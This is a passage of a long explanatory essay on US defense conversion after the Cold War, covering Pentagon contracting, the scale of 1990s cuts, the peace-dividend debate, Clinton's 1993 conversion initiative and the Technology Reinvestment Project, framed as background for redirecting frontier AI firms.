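# US defense conversion programs after the Cold War, and what they imply for redirecting AI firms

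## What defense conversion meant and how large the cuts were

Defense conversion is the movement of people, plants, technology or firms from military to civilian work. The United States went through it after the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, but most of the programs called defense conversion date from the 1990s. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and Congress and two presidents cut the military budget by about a third in real terms. The federal government paid to help contractors, workers and towns find alternatives to military work. The best-known package was the five-year initiative that President Clinton announced in March 1993.

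Governments seldom shrink a technically advanced industry on purpose and then try to steer its firms and engineers toward other work. The United States did this with its defense industry after the Cold War. Its experience is relevant to what would happen to frontier AI firms, which train models at or near the limit of current capability, if an agreement restricted some of their work but not the rest.

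### How the Pentagon bought weapons

In practice, a Cold War weapons maker had one customer, the Department of Defense. The department decided what it wanted, paid for most of the research, wrote the specifications and bought the product. Only about a tenth of American military output went abroad, and the government controlled those sales too.

This single buyer bought from a small number of sellers. *Converting the Cold War Economy* (Markusen and Hill 1992) reports that 25 companies received half the value of all prime contracts in 1988, and the top ten received more than a third. (A prime contractor sells directly to the government; a subcontractor supplies a prime contractor or another supplier.) Three to seven firms typically bid on any one weapon, and often only one did.

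The government usually paid for the development of new weapons through cost-plus-fee contracts. The contractor recorded its spending on labor, materials and overhead, and the government reimbursed whatever its auditors allowed and added a fee as profit. Suppose the two sides expect a radar to cost $100 million and fix the fee at $8 million. If costs match the estimate, the government pays $108 million. If they reach $130 million, it pays $138 million, and the contractor loses nothing on the overrun. Negotiators also based the fee on the next contract on its expected costs, so a firm with high costs could expect a larger fee. Production contracts more often carried a fixed price, though negotiators usually built that price up from the contractor's own cost records. Some firms took the risk of fixed-price contracts for development as well, and by the early 1990s several had lost heavily on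 them.

The Pentagon based what it paid contractors on their costs, so it had to check those costs. It had more than 25,000 auditors, investigators and inspectors, according to *Defense Companies*, a chapter of *After the Cold War* (1992) by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology. Contractors employed tens of thousands of their own auditors to respond to them, and included the expense in their prices. Contractors also had to meet military specifications, which often dictated how to manufacture a part as well as what it had to do. Rockwell Collins, a leading maker of military and civilian aircraft electronics, shared research between the two businesses but kept nearly everything else separate, because the specifications and accounting rules would have made its civilian products too expensive.

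Other rules had the same effect. Schmidt (1993) pointed out in *The Technology Reinvestment Project*, a paper for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), that contractors usually had to give the department their rights in technical data, which could keep them from using a military technology in a civilian product. Secrecy requirements were also costly and deterred commercial firms that might otherwise have sold to the military.

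Over forty years, defense and civilian businesses became increasingly different. According to Markusen and Hill, the federal government paid for 82 percent of aerospace research and development in 1989 and 3 percent of that in iron and steel. Defense firms became very good at maximizing performance in short production runs and at dealing with auditors, but they had little practice in making things cheaply in large numbers and hardly any in finding customers.

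### The size of the cut

The cuts followed a build-up in which military budgets rose by about half in real terms between 1980 and 1985. Congress then began to reduce budget authority, which is permission to commit money. Outlays, the money spent, did not start falling until about 1989, because the Pentagon pays for a weapon over several years. Estimates of the cut therefore depend on the measure and the starting year.

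Schmidt put defense outlays at $332 billion in 1990 and $308 billion in 1992, with $228 billion planned for 1998, all in 1993 dollars. The planned fall from 1990 to 1998 was 31 percent. Looking back in *A Just Transition?*, Powers and Markusen (1999) also found a cut of about a third. Weapons purchases fell much faster than the budget as a whole. Powers and Markusen put the drop at nearly 70 percent, but the outlays they report fell by a little over half, from $110 billion in 1987 to $51 billion in 1996. They may have taken the larger number from budget authority, which peaked earlier.

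As orders fell, private employment that depended on defense dropped 40 percent, from 3.5 million jobs in 1987 to 2.1 million in 1996. Some 922,000 of the lost jobs were in manufacturing. Schmidt's figures are higher because they include soldiers and civil servants: 5.5 million defense-related jobs in 1992, and about 4 million expected by 1998.

The cut was large measured from the 1980s peak, but much more modest measured over the whole Cold War. According to The American Prospect (2001), real military spending in the 1990s ran at about 85 percent of the Cold War average and was barely below its level before the build-up began. Weapons purchases in 1996 were back at roughly their 1979 level, but Powers and Markusen found that this spending supported far fewer defense production jobs than in 1979. They attributed the difference to mergers, leaner production methods and the transfer of some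 work to the countries that bought the weapons.

Earlier defense cuts had been far bigger. Defense spending fell from 38.7 percent of gross national product at its World War II peak to 3.2 percent by 1948, and 12.4 million people left the defense industries in those years. The economy absorbed them with little trouble because households had savings to spend, the government had begun planning in 1943, and many manufacturers went back to what they had made before. Carmakers took their tooling out of storage and were producing 1942 models within weeks. A missile plant of the 1980s had no earlier product to go back to. The cuts after the Korean and Vietnam wars were much smaller than those of the 1940s but coincided with recessions.

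National averages for the 1990s also understate how hard the cuts hit some places. Even assuming deep cuts, the Office of Technology Assessment expected the country to lose about 250,000 defense jobs a year between 1991 and 2001, or only 0.2 percent of all employment. But eight states held about half of the defense jobs, and by a rough estimate, 160 of the country's 3,137 counties depended heavily on them. Los Angeles lost 127,000 jobs in aerospace between 1988 and 1994, or 45 percent of its aerospace jobs.

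Company averages mislead in the same way, because defense dependence, the share of sales that goes to military customers, can be low for a firm but close to total for one of its plants. General Electric drew only about a sixth of its 1990 revenue from government sales of any kind, but its aerospace division in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, was entirely a defense business. Employment at the division fell from 7,800 in 1986 to fewer than 3,000 in 1991, in an area with about 41,000 workers.

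### What people meant by conversion

Schmidt noted that people used "defense conversion" ambiguously, and distinguished three meanings. The first was planning alternative uses for a particular plant so that its workers could stay and make civilian products. The second was the structural change in an entire economy when military budgets fall, regardless of which plants survive. The third was a change in military purchasing, in which the Pentagon would widely use commercial products and practices, and the separate civilian and military industrial bases would merge.

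Discussions of this last idea use three terms. Dual-use technology has both military and civilian uses, as memory chips do. Spin-off is the use of military technology in civilian products, as happened with microwaves and numerically controlled machine tools. Spin-on is the use of civilian technology in weapons, where commercial parts may be cheaper or better than the military's own. The head of one big defense firm, quoted by Schmidt, pointed out that tanks and submarines have no dual-use version. Components such as electronics and communications equipment were more likely candidates, so subcontractors stood to gain more than prime contractors.

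Diversification differs from conversion in that a firm adds civilian lines of business whether or not it reuses its defense plants and workers. The quickest way to diversify is to buy a company that already has customers. Raytheon, the maker of the Patriot missile, bought the appliance maker Amana in 1965 and by 1990 earned nearly half its revenue from nonmilitary business. But it laid off 8,000 people as the Vietnam War wound down, mostly from defense plants around Boston, and few of its defense employees ever moved to its civilian businesses.

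Whether a case counts as conversion can depend on the definition. Suppose a plant employs 1,000 people to build missile guidance units, and the Pentagon ends the order. The owner closes the plant, dismisses everyone and uses its cash to buy a profitable kitchen appliance maker in another state. Two years later, 900 of the former workers have civilian jobs. The Pentagon buys its next guidance units from an electronics firm that builds them on the same production line as car sensors.

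Anyone who wanted the plant to find a new use would have to call this a failure, since the building is empty and the workforce has scattered. An economist looking at the whole economy would call it a success, or mostly a success, depending on what the 900 workers now earn. An official who wanted to merge the military and civilian industrial bases would be pleased, because civilian demand for car sensors now helps keep a military supplier in business. The owner has also succeeded in diversifying.

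Suppose that the plant had kept 900 of its own workers and switched entirely to hospital scanners. Advocates of plant reuse would count this as a success, but the official would have lost a supplier. A claim that conversion worked or failed is therefore hard to interpret unless the speaker says whether they are counting plants, jobs, profits or suppliers.

The Defense Conversion Commission, which began work in April 1992 to assess the cutbacks, defined conversion as shifting the people, skills, technology, equipment and facilities of defense into "alternative economic applications". *Analysis of Defense Conversion Legislation* (Alison and Almquist, 1993), an annex to the commission's report, explained that these applications could include continuing to produce for defense markets. It is hard to see what would count as failure under a definition that wide. The narrow sense, reuse of the same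 plant and workforce, is at least easy to check.

### The campaign for compulsory planning

Plant reuse was also the first of these ideas to have a political movement behind it. Its leading figure was Seymour Melman, a Columbia University professor who edited *A Strategy for American Security* (Melman, McCarthy and colleagues, 1963), a proposed alternative to the 1964 military budget. A year later, in a speech printed as *Science in the Service of Peace* (McGovern, 1964), Senator George McGovern proposed a four-point program for the scientific and economic resources that defense cutbacks would free. During the late 1970s and the 1980s, members of Congress introduced bills that would have required contractors to draw up alternative-use plans while they still had military work. *Moving from a War Economy to a Peace Economy*, an article in The Humanist, describes a full version of the scheme.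 Each plant would have a committee, with half its members named by management and half by the workforce. Workers would receive income support during the changeover. A national commission under the secretary of commerce would publish a planning manual and encourage governments to invest in public works, which would create customers for the converted plants. According to ProPublica's summary, the *Defense Alternative Use Committee Act* (1993), a later bill, would have made a plant committee of this kind a condition of contract at every facility with at least 100 employees.

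None of these bills became law. Markusen and Hill blamed resistance from the Pentagon and the contractors, which is plausible because the bills would have given employees a formal part in decisions that managers had always made alone. But Markusen and Hill advocated such planning themselves, and resistance is probably not the whole explanation. Military spending rose for much of the 1980s, so planning for its decline did not seem urgent. The idea also had few results to show. Unions and local activists had tried hard to persuade several threatened defense plants to convert, but as of early 1992 the Office of Technology Assessment knew of no case in which they had succeeded. When spending did fall, Congress chose to help workers and communities after the fact. In 1990 it provided $150 million to retrain displaced workers and $50 million for communities to plan new development.

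Without compulsory plans in each plant, adjustment depended on separate federal programs, on state and local efforts, and on what the companies chose to do. A government that takes on such a program has to work through these steps:

1. Decide where the savings go. Money that leaves the defense budget can reduce the deficit, pay for tax cuts or buy civilian goods, and only the last of these directly creates orders that a former contractor might fill.
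2. Choose projects and pay for them, which means settling who picks, by what criteria, and how much of the cost the firm has to bear.
3. Find civilian customers. A company that has sold to one buyer for decades has no sales network and may not know what its product ought to cost.
4. Help the workers and communities that lose their defense income anyway.
5. Measure the results. Alison and Almquist wanted every program to have a clear objective, a baseline for comparison, and rules for ending the help. They also wanted it to count outcomes such as jobs and sales, because the number of grants awarded shows only that money went out. This step comes last in time, but officials have to prepare for it at the start, since a baseline is very hard to reconstruct afterwards.

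## Deciding where the savings go: the peace dividend and the 1993 initiative

A peace dividend is the resources freed when defense spending falls. Nobody can observe it directly, because it is the difference between what a government spends on defense and what it would otherwise have spent. Economists have to assume that second path of spending, which they call a baseline. Any claim about the size of the dividend, or about who received it, depends on the baseline used.

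### How large the dividend was

The simplest baseline assumes that defense spending would have stayed at its 1990 level. By Schmidt's figures, President Clinton's plan would save $104 billion a year by 1998 compared with that baseline, in 1993 dollars. Clinton's 1993 conversion initiative was to cost $19.3 billion over five years, or about $3.9 billion a year, which is less than 4 percent of the 1998 saving.

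Other baselines give very different dividends. Measured from 1992, the saving in 1998 is only $80 billion. Much of the fall was already planned before Clinton took office. According to the Defense Conversion Commission's *Adjusting to the Drawdown* (1992), the Bush administration planned to bring outlays down to about $257 billion by 1997. Compared with the Bush plans, Clinton's defense targets saved about $104 billion in total from 1995 through 1999, a five-year figure that matches the earlier number only by coincidence. Markusen and Hill's estimate was higher. They thought the country could halve its military budget over a decade, and put the potential dividend at $140 billion a year. *The Clinton military budget*, a 1993 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, complained of an extraordinary range of numbers in circulation.

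The dividend also arrives late because outlays lag behind budget authority. In one of several scenarios the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) examined for 1991 to 1995, Congress would cut budget authority by 4 percent a year in real terms. Authority would be $14 billion lower in the first year, but outlays would be only $8 billion lower. By 1995, authority would be $68 billion lower and outlays $62 billion lower. CBO assumed that the savings would reduce the deficit, so it also counted the interest the government would avoid, which it would not avoid if it spent the savings on something else, such as highways.

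A government can commit a recurring annual saving only once. If Congress uses $10 billion a year of former defense money to hire teachers, it has to keep paying them, and only a further cut will free more money. The Weekly Standard (1997) accused both parties of forgetting this when a budget deal cut defense by another $80 billion or so over five years: "We keep cashing in the same 'peace dividend' over and over." This is unfair as arithmetic, because a new cut does free new money, but the magazine's underlying objection was that keeping the peace cost nearly as much as the Cold War had.

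The Defense Conversion Commission thought the true peace dividend was the chance to put the people and resources released from defense to other productive use, and that money was the wrong measure of it. If a radar engineer loses her job and spends a year looking for another, the Treasury saves the cost of her work, but the country gains nothing that year from her being free to do something else.

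### Where the savings went

Until the autumn of 1993, federal law largely determined where defense savings went. The Budget Enforcement Act of 1990 set separate annual ceilings on defense, international and domestic spending through fiscal year 1993. Defense spending was below its ceiling, but domestic spending was close to its own, so Congress could not move the difference into schools or railways. A dollar cut from defense reduced the deficit unless Congress spent it elsewhere in the defense budget. The Congressional Budget Office advised that merging the three ceilings for 1993 would not cut the deficit but could help redirect money from defense toward infrastructure, education and research.

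The ceilings also explain why Congress placed the 1993 conversion money in the Pentagon's budget, which had room for it. The Pentagon then transferred some of it to the departments of Labor and Commerce.

After 1993 a single ceiling covered all three categories, and the government could choose where the savings went. Clinton proposed to cut the deficit and increase public investment. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that his program would reduce the deficit from $308 billion in 1993 to $205 billion in 1997, whereas it would rise to $322 billion under unchanged policies.

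It is harder to say how much of the defense savings went to reducing the deficit. Greg Bischak, an economist with the National Commission for Economic Conversion and Disarmament, wrote in Foreign Policy In Focus that 80 percent of the $81 billion saved between 1993 and 1997 went there. He appears to have reached this figure by subtraction. By his count, the government put $16.5 billion into programs it called conversion, which leaves $64.5 billion, or 80 percent, but nobody traced that money to the Treasury.

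Bischak gave no baseline for the $81 billion. That figure is too small to be the saving from either 1990 or 1992 spending, so he probably measured it against an earlier budget plan. The table below shows how the saving changes with other baselines, assuming outlays fell evenly from $308 billion in 1992 to the planned $228 billion in 1998.

| Baseline | Savings, 1993–97 | Share left after $16.5 billion for conversion |
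|---|---|---|
| Bischak's figure | $81 billion | 80% |
| Spending stays at its 1992 level | about $200 billion | 92% |
| Spending stays at its 1990 level | about $320 billion | 95% |

The amount spent on conversion also depends on how conversion is defined. Bischak's $16.5 billion includes $3.4 billion in benefits for people leaving the armed forces and $6.8 billion for defense technology, of which he thought only 12 percent had any real conversion benefit. Without the benefits for departing personnel and the other 88 percent of the technology money, about $7 billion remains, or 9 percent of his $81 billion.

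Saying that the defense savings went to reducing the deficit is partly a choice of description. Civilian programs other than conversion also grew in these years, as the Weekly Standard noted with disapproval, and one could equally say that the savings paid for them. The figures do support the claim that conversion programs received a small part of the dividend, whichever baseline is used. Deficit reduction was also the declared aim of both administrations, so Bischak was probably right that most of the money went there, even though his percentage is uncertain.

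### The case for relying on growth

Murray Weidenbaum, who had chaired President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, wanted the government to cut the defense budget and then do very little. As his critic Ann Markusen described his argument in The American Prospect, contractors are best at making weapons and should shrink if the country needs fewer of them. The savings would go toward reducing the deficit. The government would then borrow less, interest rates would fall, and businesses would invest more and hire the workers contractors had laid off, without officials having to guess what those workers should make next.

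The size of the problem supported this view. According to the Defense Conversion Commission, defense spending was falling by an average of 0.26 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) a year, compared with 0.48 percent after Vietnam and 1.43 percent after Korea. The commission ran six computer simulations comparing the planned cuts with a baseline of constant 1992 spending. In the simulations, the cuts lowered annual growth by a quarter to half a percentage point for a few years and left 1995 unemployment up to half a point (roughly 600,000 people) above the baseline. But the oil price rises of the 1970s had caused annual output losses 50 to 100 percent larger, and the simulated long-run effect of the defense cuts was neutral or slightly positive.

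In *Economic Conversion in Perspective*, Goldman and Kapstein argued that conversion happens across a whole economy, as labor and capital move to new industries, and that converting individual plants has mostly failed. After the Algerian War, for example, France had to find other uses for many of its naval shipyards. The yards in Brittany looked technically easier to convert than those on the Mediterranean. But the Mediterranean economy was growing, and its shipyards became marinas or repaired yachts, while some of their workers found jobs in tourism. Brittany was in a slump, and by the late 1960s the state had spent far more there than planned and judged the program a failure.

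Neither the commission nor Goldman and Kapstein held Weidenbaum's position, though both could be cited in support of it. The commission called the general condition of the economy "the most critical factor" in adjustment. It rejected large new programs, such as high-speed trains, as a way of offsetting the defense cuts, and said such projects should be judged on their own merits. It also doubted that technology programs would help much during the transition, because companies had told it that a new technology can take a decade or more to reach the market.

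Yet the commission also wanted the government to step in where markets worked badly or adjusted too slowly, and it thought defense conversion had both problems. It recommended stronger help for displaced workers, better planning in the affected towns, and dual-use research where the military benefit was clear. It also cared how the savings were used. In its simulations, GDP in 2001 was about 1 percent, or $60 billion, higher if the country invested the savings than if it consumed them. But the commission's advice on growth was thin. It listed tax credits, banking reform, deficit reduction and other proposals as worth considering, and said that the full range of growth policy lay outside its charter.

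Goldman and Kapstein moved further away from Weidenbaum's position. They rejected reliance on the "magic of the marketplace" and wanted governments to keep up total demand as military orders fell. They listed five ways to do this: buying more civilian goods, cutting taxes, lowering interest rates, promoting exports, and making transfers to displaced workers and industries. They opposed promising workers that a particular plant would survive, but that is compatible with a good deal of public spending.

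### The case for public investment

In a study published by the Economic Policy Institute, Markusen and Hill disputed the argument that a smaller deficit would lead to new jobs. They argued that when the government stops buying weapons and buys nothing in their place, total sales fall. A business that expects lower sales may not build a new factory even if it can borrow cheaply, or it may build one in Mexico or Singapore. Interest rates might not fall anyway, because the Federal Reserve considers inflation when it sets them. CBO itself had warned that using the dividend to reduce the deficit could lower output and employment in the short run.

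Markusen and Hill proposed instead that the government take on new civilian missions in fields such as transportation, housing, renewable energy and the environment. They thought the Cold War had shown how to do this. The Pentagon had paid for research in aerospace, communications and electronics and then bought the products, so firms had a reliable market while the technology was immature. A civilian agency could do the same for electric vehicles or solid waste treatment, and former defense contractors could bid for the work. The proposal also suited firms that were used to selling to a government.

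Bischak made the same case, saying that defense companies "are motivated to follow the money". He reported that contractors had moved into air traffic control, environmental cleanup and mass transportation where the government was spending more. He wanted every dollar of defense savings to go to public investment, and thought conversion had stalled nationally because civilian budgets were shrinking.

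There was also a political argument for spending on the transition. In The American Prospect, Markusen pointed out that companies, unions and towns lobby together to save weapons programs when they have no other prospects. A government that spends too little on the transition may therefore never get the savings. She cited $11 billion that Congress had added to the military budget, mainly for Cold War systems such as the B-2 bomber and the Seawolf submarine. Goldman and Kapstein similarly feared that in a stagnant economy governments would keep defense firms going to protect jobs.

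The two camps agree that former defense workers need someone to buy what they make next. They disagree about whether private customers will appear soon enough, which depends largely on how much slack the economy has. In a recession, a public order for buses employs people who would otherwise be idle. Near full employment, it mostly draws workers away from other jobs, so the order is justified only if the buses themselves are worth having.

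The historical evidence is less decisive than either side suggests. The Mediterranean shipyards found private customers, but Brittany's failure also fits the view that conversion needs demand from somewhere. Goldman and Kapstein themselves noted that the American economy after the Second World War was supported not only by household savings but also by the GI Bill, which helped veterans buy homes, and the Marshall Plan, through which American taxpayers financed exports to Europe. The commission's simulations are also inconclusive, because the $60 billion gain came from investing the savings rather than consuming them, and private investment could produce that gain as well as public investment could.

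The national economy did better in the 1990s than Markusen and Hill had feared. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Defense Sector* (1995) that nondefense employment grew by 13 million between 1987 and 1995, while defense-related employment, including soldiers, fell by about 2.2 million. That is nearly six jobs gained for each one lost. These figures count in favor of relying on growth, but they don't show whether the people who lost defense jobs got the new ones, or how many more jobs public investment might have created.

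### The 1992 act

Neither camp got its way in Washington. In October 1992, Congress had already passed the Defense Conversion, Reinvestment, and Transition Assistance Act as part of the annual defense legislation, authorizing about $1.5 billion for 26 fairly small programs. About $686 million was for people, mostly those leaving the armed forces or the Pentagon's civilian workforce, and $132 million was for communities. The remaining $694 million was for industry and technology, including the programs that became the Technology Reinvestment Project (TRP), which shared the cost of dual-use research with companies.

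The Defense Conversion Commission reviewed the act two months later and found that many of its programs had no clear objective or measurable outcome. One would spend $65 million to turn 1,000 to 2,000 people into teachers or teacher's aides, at $32,500 to $65,000 each. Another would set up advice centers for manufacturers that duplicated centers other agencies already ran. The Commission did like the partnerships for dual-use research, which had clear objectives and required companies to pay a share of the cost.

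The commission wanted to move many of the programs out of the Pentagon and into agencies whose own missions they served. It also wanted the Executive Office of the President to take charge. An interagency committee for economic adjustment already existed, but its cabinet-level members had never met. Clinton partly followed this advice by assigning coordination to his new National Economic Council.

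### What the 1993 initiative contained

Clinton announced his five-year plan on March 11, 1993. Schmidt's table of planned budget authority shows three main parts.

| Millions of dollars | 1993 | 1997 | Total, 1993–97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers and communities | 718 | 1,148 | 5,288 |
| Pentagon dual-use research, including the TRP | 927 | 890 | 4,487 |
| Other federal technology programs | 47 | 3,175 | 9,515 |
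| Total | 1,692 | 5,213 | 19,290 |

The largest part had the weakest connection to defense. Almost half the money was for technology programs outside the Pentagon, such as civil aviation research at NASA and work on "information highways". These programs barely existed in the 1993 budget but accounted for nearly all the planned growth after 1994. The Pentagon had not finished reviewing its own programs, so officials repeated their 1994 amounts as placeholders for 1995 through 1997. These placeholders made up about a quarter of the five-year total.

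Officials also had to decide how much of a general program to count as defense conversion. Gene Sperling, a White House economic adviser, explained their method in *Press Briefing by Deputy Assistant to the President for Economic Policy* (1993). The administration planned to spend $2 billion a year on retraining workers who had lost their jobs for any reason. It guessed that 15 to 20 percent would go to people displaced by defense cuts, so it counted $300 million to $400 million a year. It counted half of many technology programs that would substantially help defense companies, such as $100 million of a $200 million program. Where officials saw direct opportunities for conversion, they counted the whole program. They left out highways, the National Science Foundation and the tax credit for research.

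Sperling called these estimates conservative and admitted there was "no exact science" to them. Counting a share of a general program is reasonable, because a laid-off machinist benefits from retraining whether or not the program has "defense" in its name. The 50 percent rule is harder to justify, because nobody had measured what share of the technology money would reach defense firms, and Schmidt noted that the degree of benefit was unclear.

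The same freedom shaped the figures for 1993, which Congress and the White House counted in three different ways. GAO's *Defense Conversion* (1994), published in January of that year, compared the lists:

- The authorization act contained 26 programs worth $1,512 million.
- The appropriations act, with its accompanying report, gave those programs less but added 14 others, for a total of $1,767 million.
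- Clinton's list came to $1,669 million in Pentagon money. It cut the 26 original programs by a third and added 12 that the Pentagon had funded before but Congress had not counted as conversion.

Clinton's 12 additions were worth $520 million, or 31 percent of his total. They included $152 million for high-definition displays and $50 million for the Junior Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which gives military instruction in high schools. He reduced the amount for early military retirement from $254 million to $53 million. The three totals were within about $250 million of each other, but their contents differed much more.

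The total for conversion spending depended heavily on which programs were counted. A consulting institute identified another 116 federal and state programs that might ease the effects of the cuts, including unemployment insurance and student loans. These programs cost more than $20 billion in 1993 alone, more than the entire five-year initiative.

### Why the totals differ

Published figures for the initiative range from $16.5 billion to $24.1 billion. The lower figures are partly the result of counting money provided rather than money planned, and the higher figures include programs added later.

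The original plan was worth between $19 billion and $20 billion. Schmidt gives $19.3 billion, Sperling said $19.5 billion, and GAO's *Defense Conversion* (1994), a second report issued in June, gives $19.6 billion. By February 1994 the White House budget office had raised its estimate to $21.6 billion. GAO's 1995 report gives $21.6 billion as the original figure, which is probably a mistake, since it contradicts GAO's account from the year before. By early 1995 the estimate had reached $24.1 billion, with $16.7 billion for technology and $7.4 billion for workers and communities.

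At least part of the increase came from relabeling. After the announcement, officials added existing programs to the initiative, including SEMATECH, a consortium of semiconductor companies that had received federal support for years. The amount counted for the Pentagon's research grants to small businesses also rose, from $92 million in Clinton's 1993 plan to $365 million in GAO's tables of June 1994, because the manager of the grant program thought that its entire budget should count.

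The balance also shifted toward the military. As the planned total grew between March 1993 and February 1994, the Pentagon's share rose from 42 to 59 percent. Its planned funding increased from about $8 billion to nearly $13 billion, while funding for all other agencies, the civilian side of the program, fell from over $11 billion to about $9 billion.

Bischak found that the government had put $16.5 billion into the programs by 1997. His categories do not match Schmidt's exactly, so comparisons with the original plan are approximate. He counted $6.8 billion for defense technology, more than the $4.5 billion planned, and only about $4.8 billion for new civilian high-tech industries, compared with the $9.5 billion planned for technology programs outside the Pentagon. Markusen used a much stricter definition in The American Prospect and put the money officially dedicated to conversion under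 Clinton at $2 billion.

### The slow start

Conversion money was slow to leave the Pentagon from the start. Sperling said more than 18 months passed before any of the $200 million Congress provided in 1990 reached the departments of Labor and Commerce. According to GAO's January report, Labor had committed $97 million of its $150 million by July 1993, and Commerce only $18 million of its $50 million.

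Congress passed the 1992 act in October, but the Pentagon did not begin to distribute the money until the day of Clinton's announcement the following March. In the White House's *Remarks by the President to Westinghouse Employees* (1993), Clinton blamed the delay on the lack of any comprehensive plan for using the money. GAO pointed to the Bush administration's opposition to many of the programs, the change of president, and the time needed to design new programs.

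At the end of July, ten months into the first fiscal year of conversion money, 20 of the 52 programs on the three lists had committed a total of $12 million. The other 32 had committed nearly $1.1 billion. About half of that was for a single program, which paid the Pentagon's civilian employees to leave and extended their health benefits. Most of the rest was for programs that had begun before 1993.

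Some of this delay was unavoidable. All the TRP's programs were among the 20, but they awarded money by competition, and proposals were not due until July 23. Awarding it faster would have meant choosing projects less carefully. GAO's June report found that the Pentagon eventually committed $598 million of the $600 million in 1993 funds for the group of programs that included the TRP.

Across all the programs it then counted, GAO found that $2.7 billion of the $3.2 billion for 1993 had been committed, and $1.9 billion of the $2.9 billion for 1994, with several months of that year left. These figures overstate the improvement, because GAO's list now included the whole small-business research budget and other programs that were already spending money. Among the newer programs, the plan to turn soldiers into teachers committed $2 million of its $65 million in 1993 and the rest a year late. A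 $50 million allocation for the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard went unused in 1993, so Congress provided it again in 1994. The Pentagon never started a $5 million program to prepare former soldiers for college.

The delays did harm because the cuts were already under way. By the commission's figures, a third of the fall in outlays planned for 1987 to 1997, and more than half of the planned fall in budget authority, had taken place by 1992. Many contractors had reduced their workforces before any money from the 1992 act was available, since a company that loses an order can foresee the drop in work years ahead.

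The plan was also vulnerable because Clinton had scheduled the largest sums for its last years. In early 1995, officials still expected spending on technology to peak in 1997. But the new Republican Congress wanted a smaller deficit and more money for defense, and many of its members were hostile to conversion. By Bischak's count, funding for all the programs peaked at $4.3 billion in 1995 and fell 43 percent by 1997, to about $2.4 billion. Clinton had originally promised $5.2 billion for that year.

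## Choosing and paying for projects: the Technology Reinvestment Project

The Technology Reinvestment Project (TRP) awarded shared-cost research grants. It accounted for about $480 million of the $1.7 billion in Clinton's conversion plan for 1993, but it dealt with defense companies more directly than any other part of the plan. Its officials had to decide which proposals to fund and how much of the cost the companies should bear. They answered to the White House, Congress and the Pentagon, which wanted different things from the program.

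### Eight programs under one name

Congress wrote the TRP into law as eight separate programs, each with its own rules on who could apply. Schmidt lists fiscal 1993 appropriations for the eight totaling $480.7 million.

| Program | What it paid for | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use critical technology partnerships | New technologies with military and civilian uses | 95.2 |
| Commercial-military integration partnerships | Civilian technologies that could improve weapons | 47.6 |
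| Regional technology alliances | Local centers for developing and testing applications | 95.2 |
| Advanced manufacturing technology partnerships | Manufacturing processes with military and civilian uses | 23.7 |
| Manufacturing extension | Advice services for small manufacturers | 95.2 |
| Dual-use assistance extension | Help for defense firms entering civilian markets | 95.2 |
| Manufacturing engineering education | University programs in manufacturing | 23.8 |
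| Manufacturing experts in the classroom | Teaching by people from industry | 4.8 |

The first four programs paid mainly for technology development and received 54 percent of the money. The Pentagon had already made similar awards. In April 1993 it agreed to match $5 million of private money for research on materials for memory chips that would hold 16 times as much as the best-selling chips of the day. The research team consisted of a materials company, three chip producers, an equipment maker and a university.

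The two extension programs received 40 percent. They paid for "technology deployment", the officials' term for spreading existing technology and business methods, mostly to firms with 500 or fewer employees. In Schmidt's hypothetical example, a community college advises local makers of military engine parts on the equipment they would need to supply parts for commercial aircraft. The extension programs were the part of the TRP closest to conversion in the ordinary sense. The remaining 6 percent went to education and training.

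A council of six agencies ran all eight programs. The director of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon research agency now called DARPA, chaired it. The other members came from the departments of Commerce, Energy and Transportation, the National Science Foundation and NASA. No interagency council had ever jointly solicited, evaluated and selected projects, and Schmidt wondered whether the agencies' ways of choosing projects would be compatible. ARPA's managers were used to picking a promising technology themselves and then cultivating it, while the Commerce Department's standards institute took proposals from any field and ranked them.

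*Assessing the Economic and National Security Benefits from Publicly Funded Technology Investments* (White, Stowsky and Hauger, 1995), the record of a round table of officials and executives, describes how the Technology Reinvestment Project chose what to fund. Agencies suggested about 150 topics, and reviewers reduced these to about a dozen broad fields, such as batteries, shipbuilding and health care technology. Teams then competed for money within those fields. Teams proposing work outside them had to show convincingly that it would have a wide effect on the economy.

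Congress had also tried to choose some of the winners by setting aside $123 million, about a quarter of the TRP's money, for specific projects in the report accompanying the 1993 appropriations act. Most entries named a technology, but when only one or two organizations worked on it, this effectively named the recipient. The council refused to follow the list because the law that created the programs required competition. It told the organizations they could apply like everyone else, though agencies remained free to fund them from other budgets.

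### How the council picked winners

The council published its formal call for proposals in mid-May 1993 and gave applicants about ten weeks to respond. Reviewers scored proposals on weighted criteria that differed for development, deployment and education projects. The criteria generally included technical merit, the benefit to national security and the economy, and the chance that the result would sell. For development projects, reviewers also considered the management plan.

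The TRP received 2,850 proposals requesting a total of $8.5 billion, 17 times the money available, according to *Second to None* (1995), a White House report by the National Economic Council, National Security Council and Office of Science and Technology Policy. About 300 experts from the Pentagon and other agencies reviewed the proposals. Between October 1993 and February 1994, the council awarded $605 million to 212 projects with about 1,600 participants. The awards exceeded the TRP's 1993 budget, so the council must have also drawn on other years' money.

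The program funded the 7 percent of proposals that reviewers had "highly recommended". It gave nothing to the many rated "recommended", the next grade down. More than 2,600 teams had prepared unsuccessful proposals, and the White House conceded in its report that this had wasted a good deal of money.

For the second competition, in 1994, the council asked for work on a few narrower technologies of direct military interest, such as data storage and infrared sensors. It held workshops on each one and encouraged teams to submit a short paper before writing a full proposal. Applicants still requested four times the money available, but 18 percent of the development proposals succeeded. In October 1994 the council awarded $200 million to 39 projects. Small research awards to small businesses brought the total for the two competitions to $820 million. The narrower topics saved applicants effort,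 but officials, rather than industry, decided more of the technical direction in advance.

Most development projects had to come from a team with at least two companies. A typical winning team had a large defense contractor, a large commercial company, one or more small firms, and a university or federal laboratory. The defense contractor usually brought the technology, and its commercial partner knew how to market a product and manufacture it cheaply. For instance, the aerospace contractor Aerojet worked on aerogels, a class of heat-insulating materials, with companies that might use them, including General Motors and Boeing. Half the development teams included a small firm in 1993, and 70 percent did in 1994, after the council made changes that included giving small firms up to 120 days after an award to find their share of the cost.

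ARPA also avoided much of the Pentagon's usual paperwork by relying heavily on flexible agreements that fell outside the federal purchasing regulations. Recipients' annual audits had to meet only ordinary accounting standards. Recipients could keep the intellectual property from their projects, but the government kept the right to take it over if a company failed to commercialize the technology within an agreed time.

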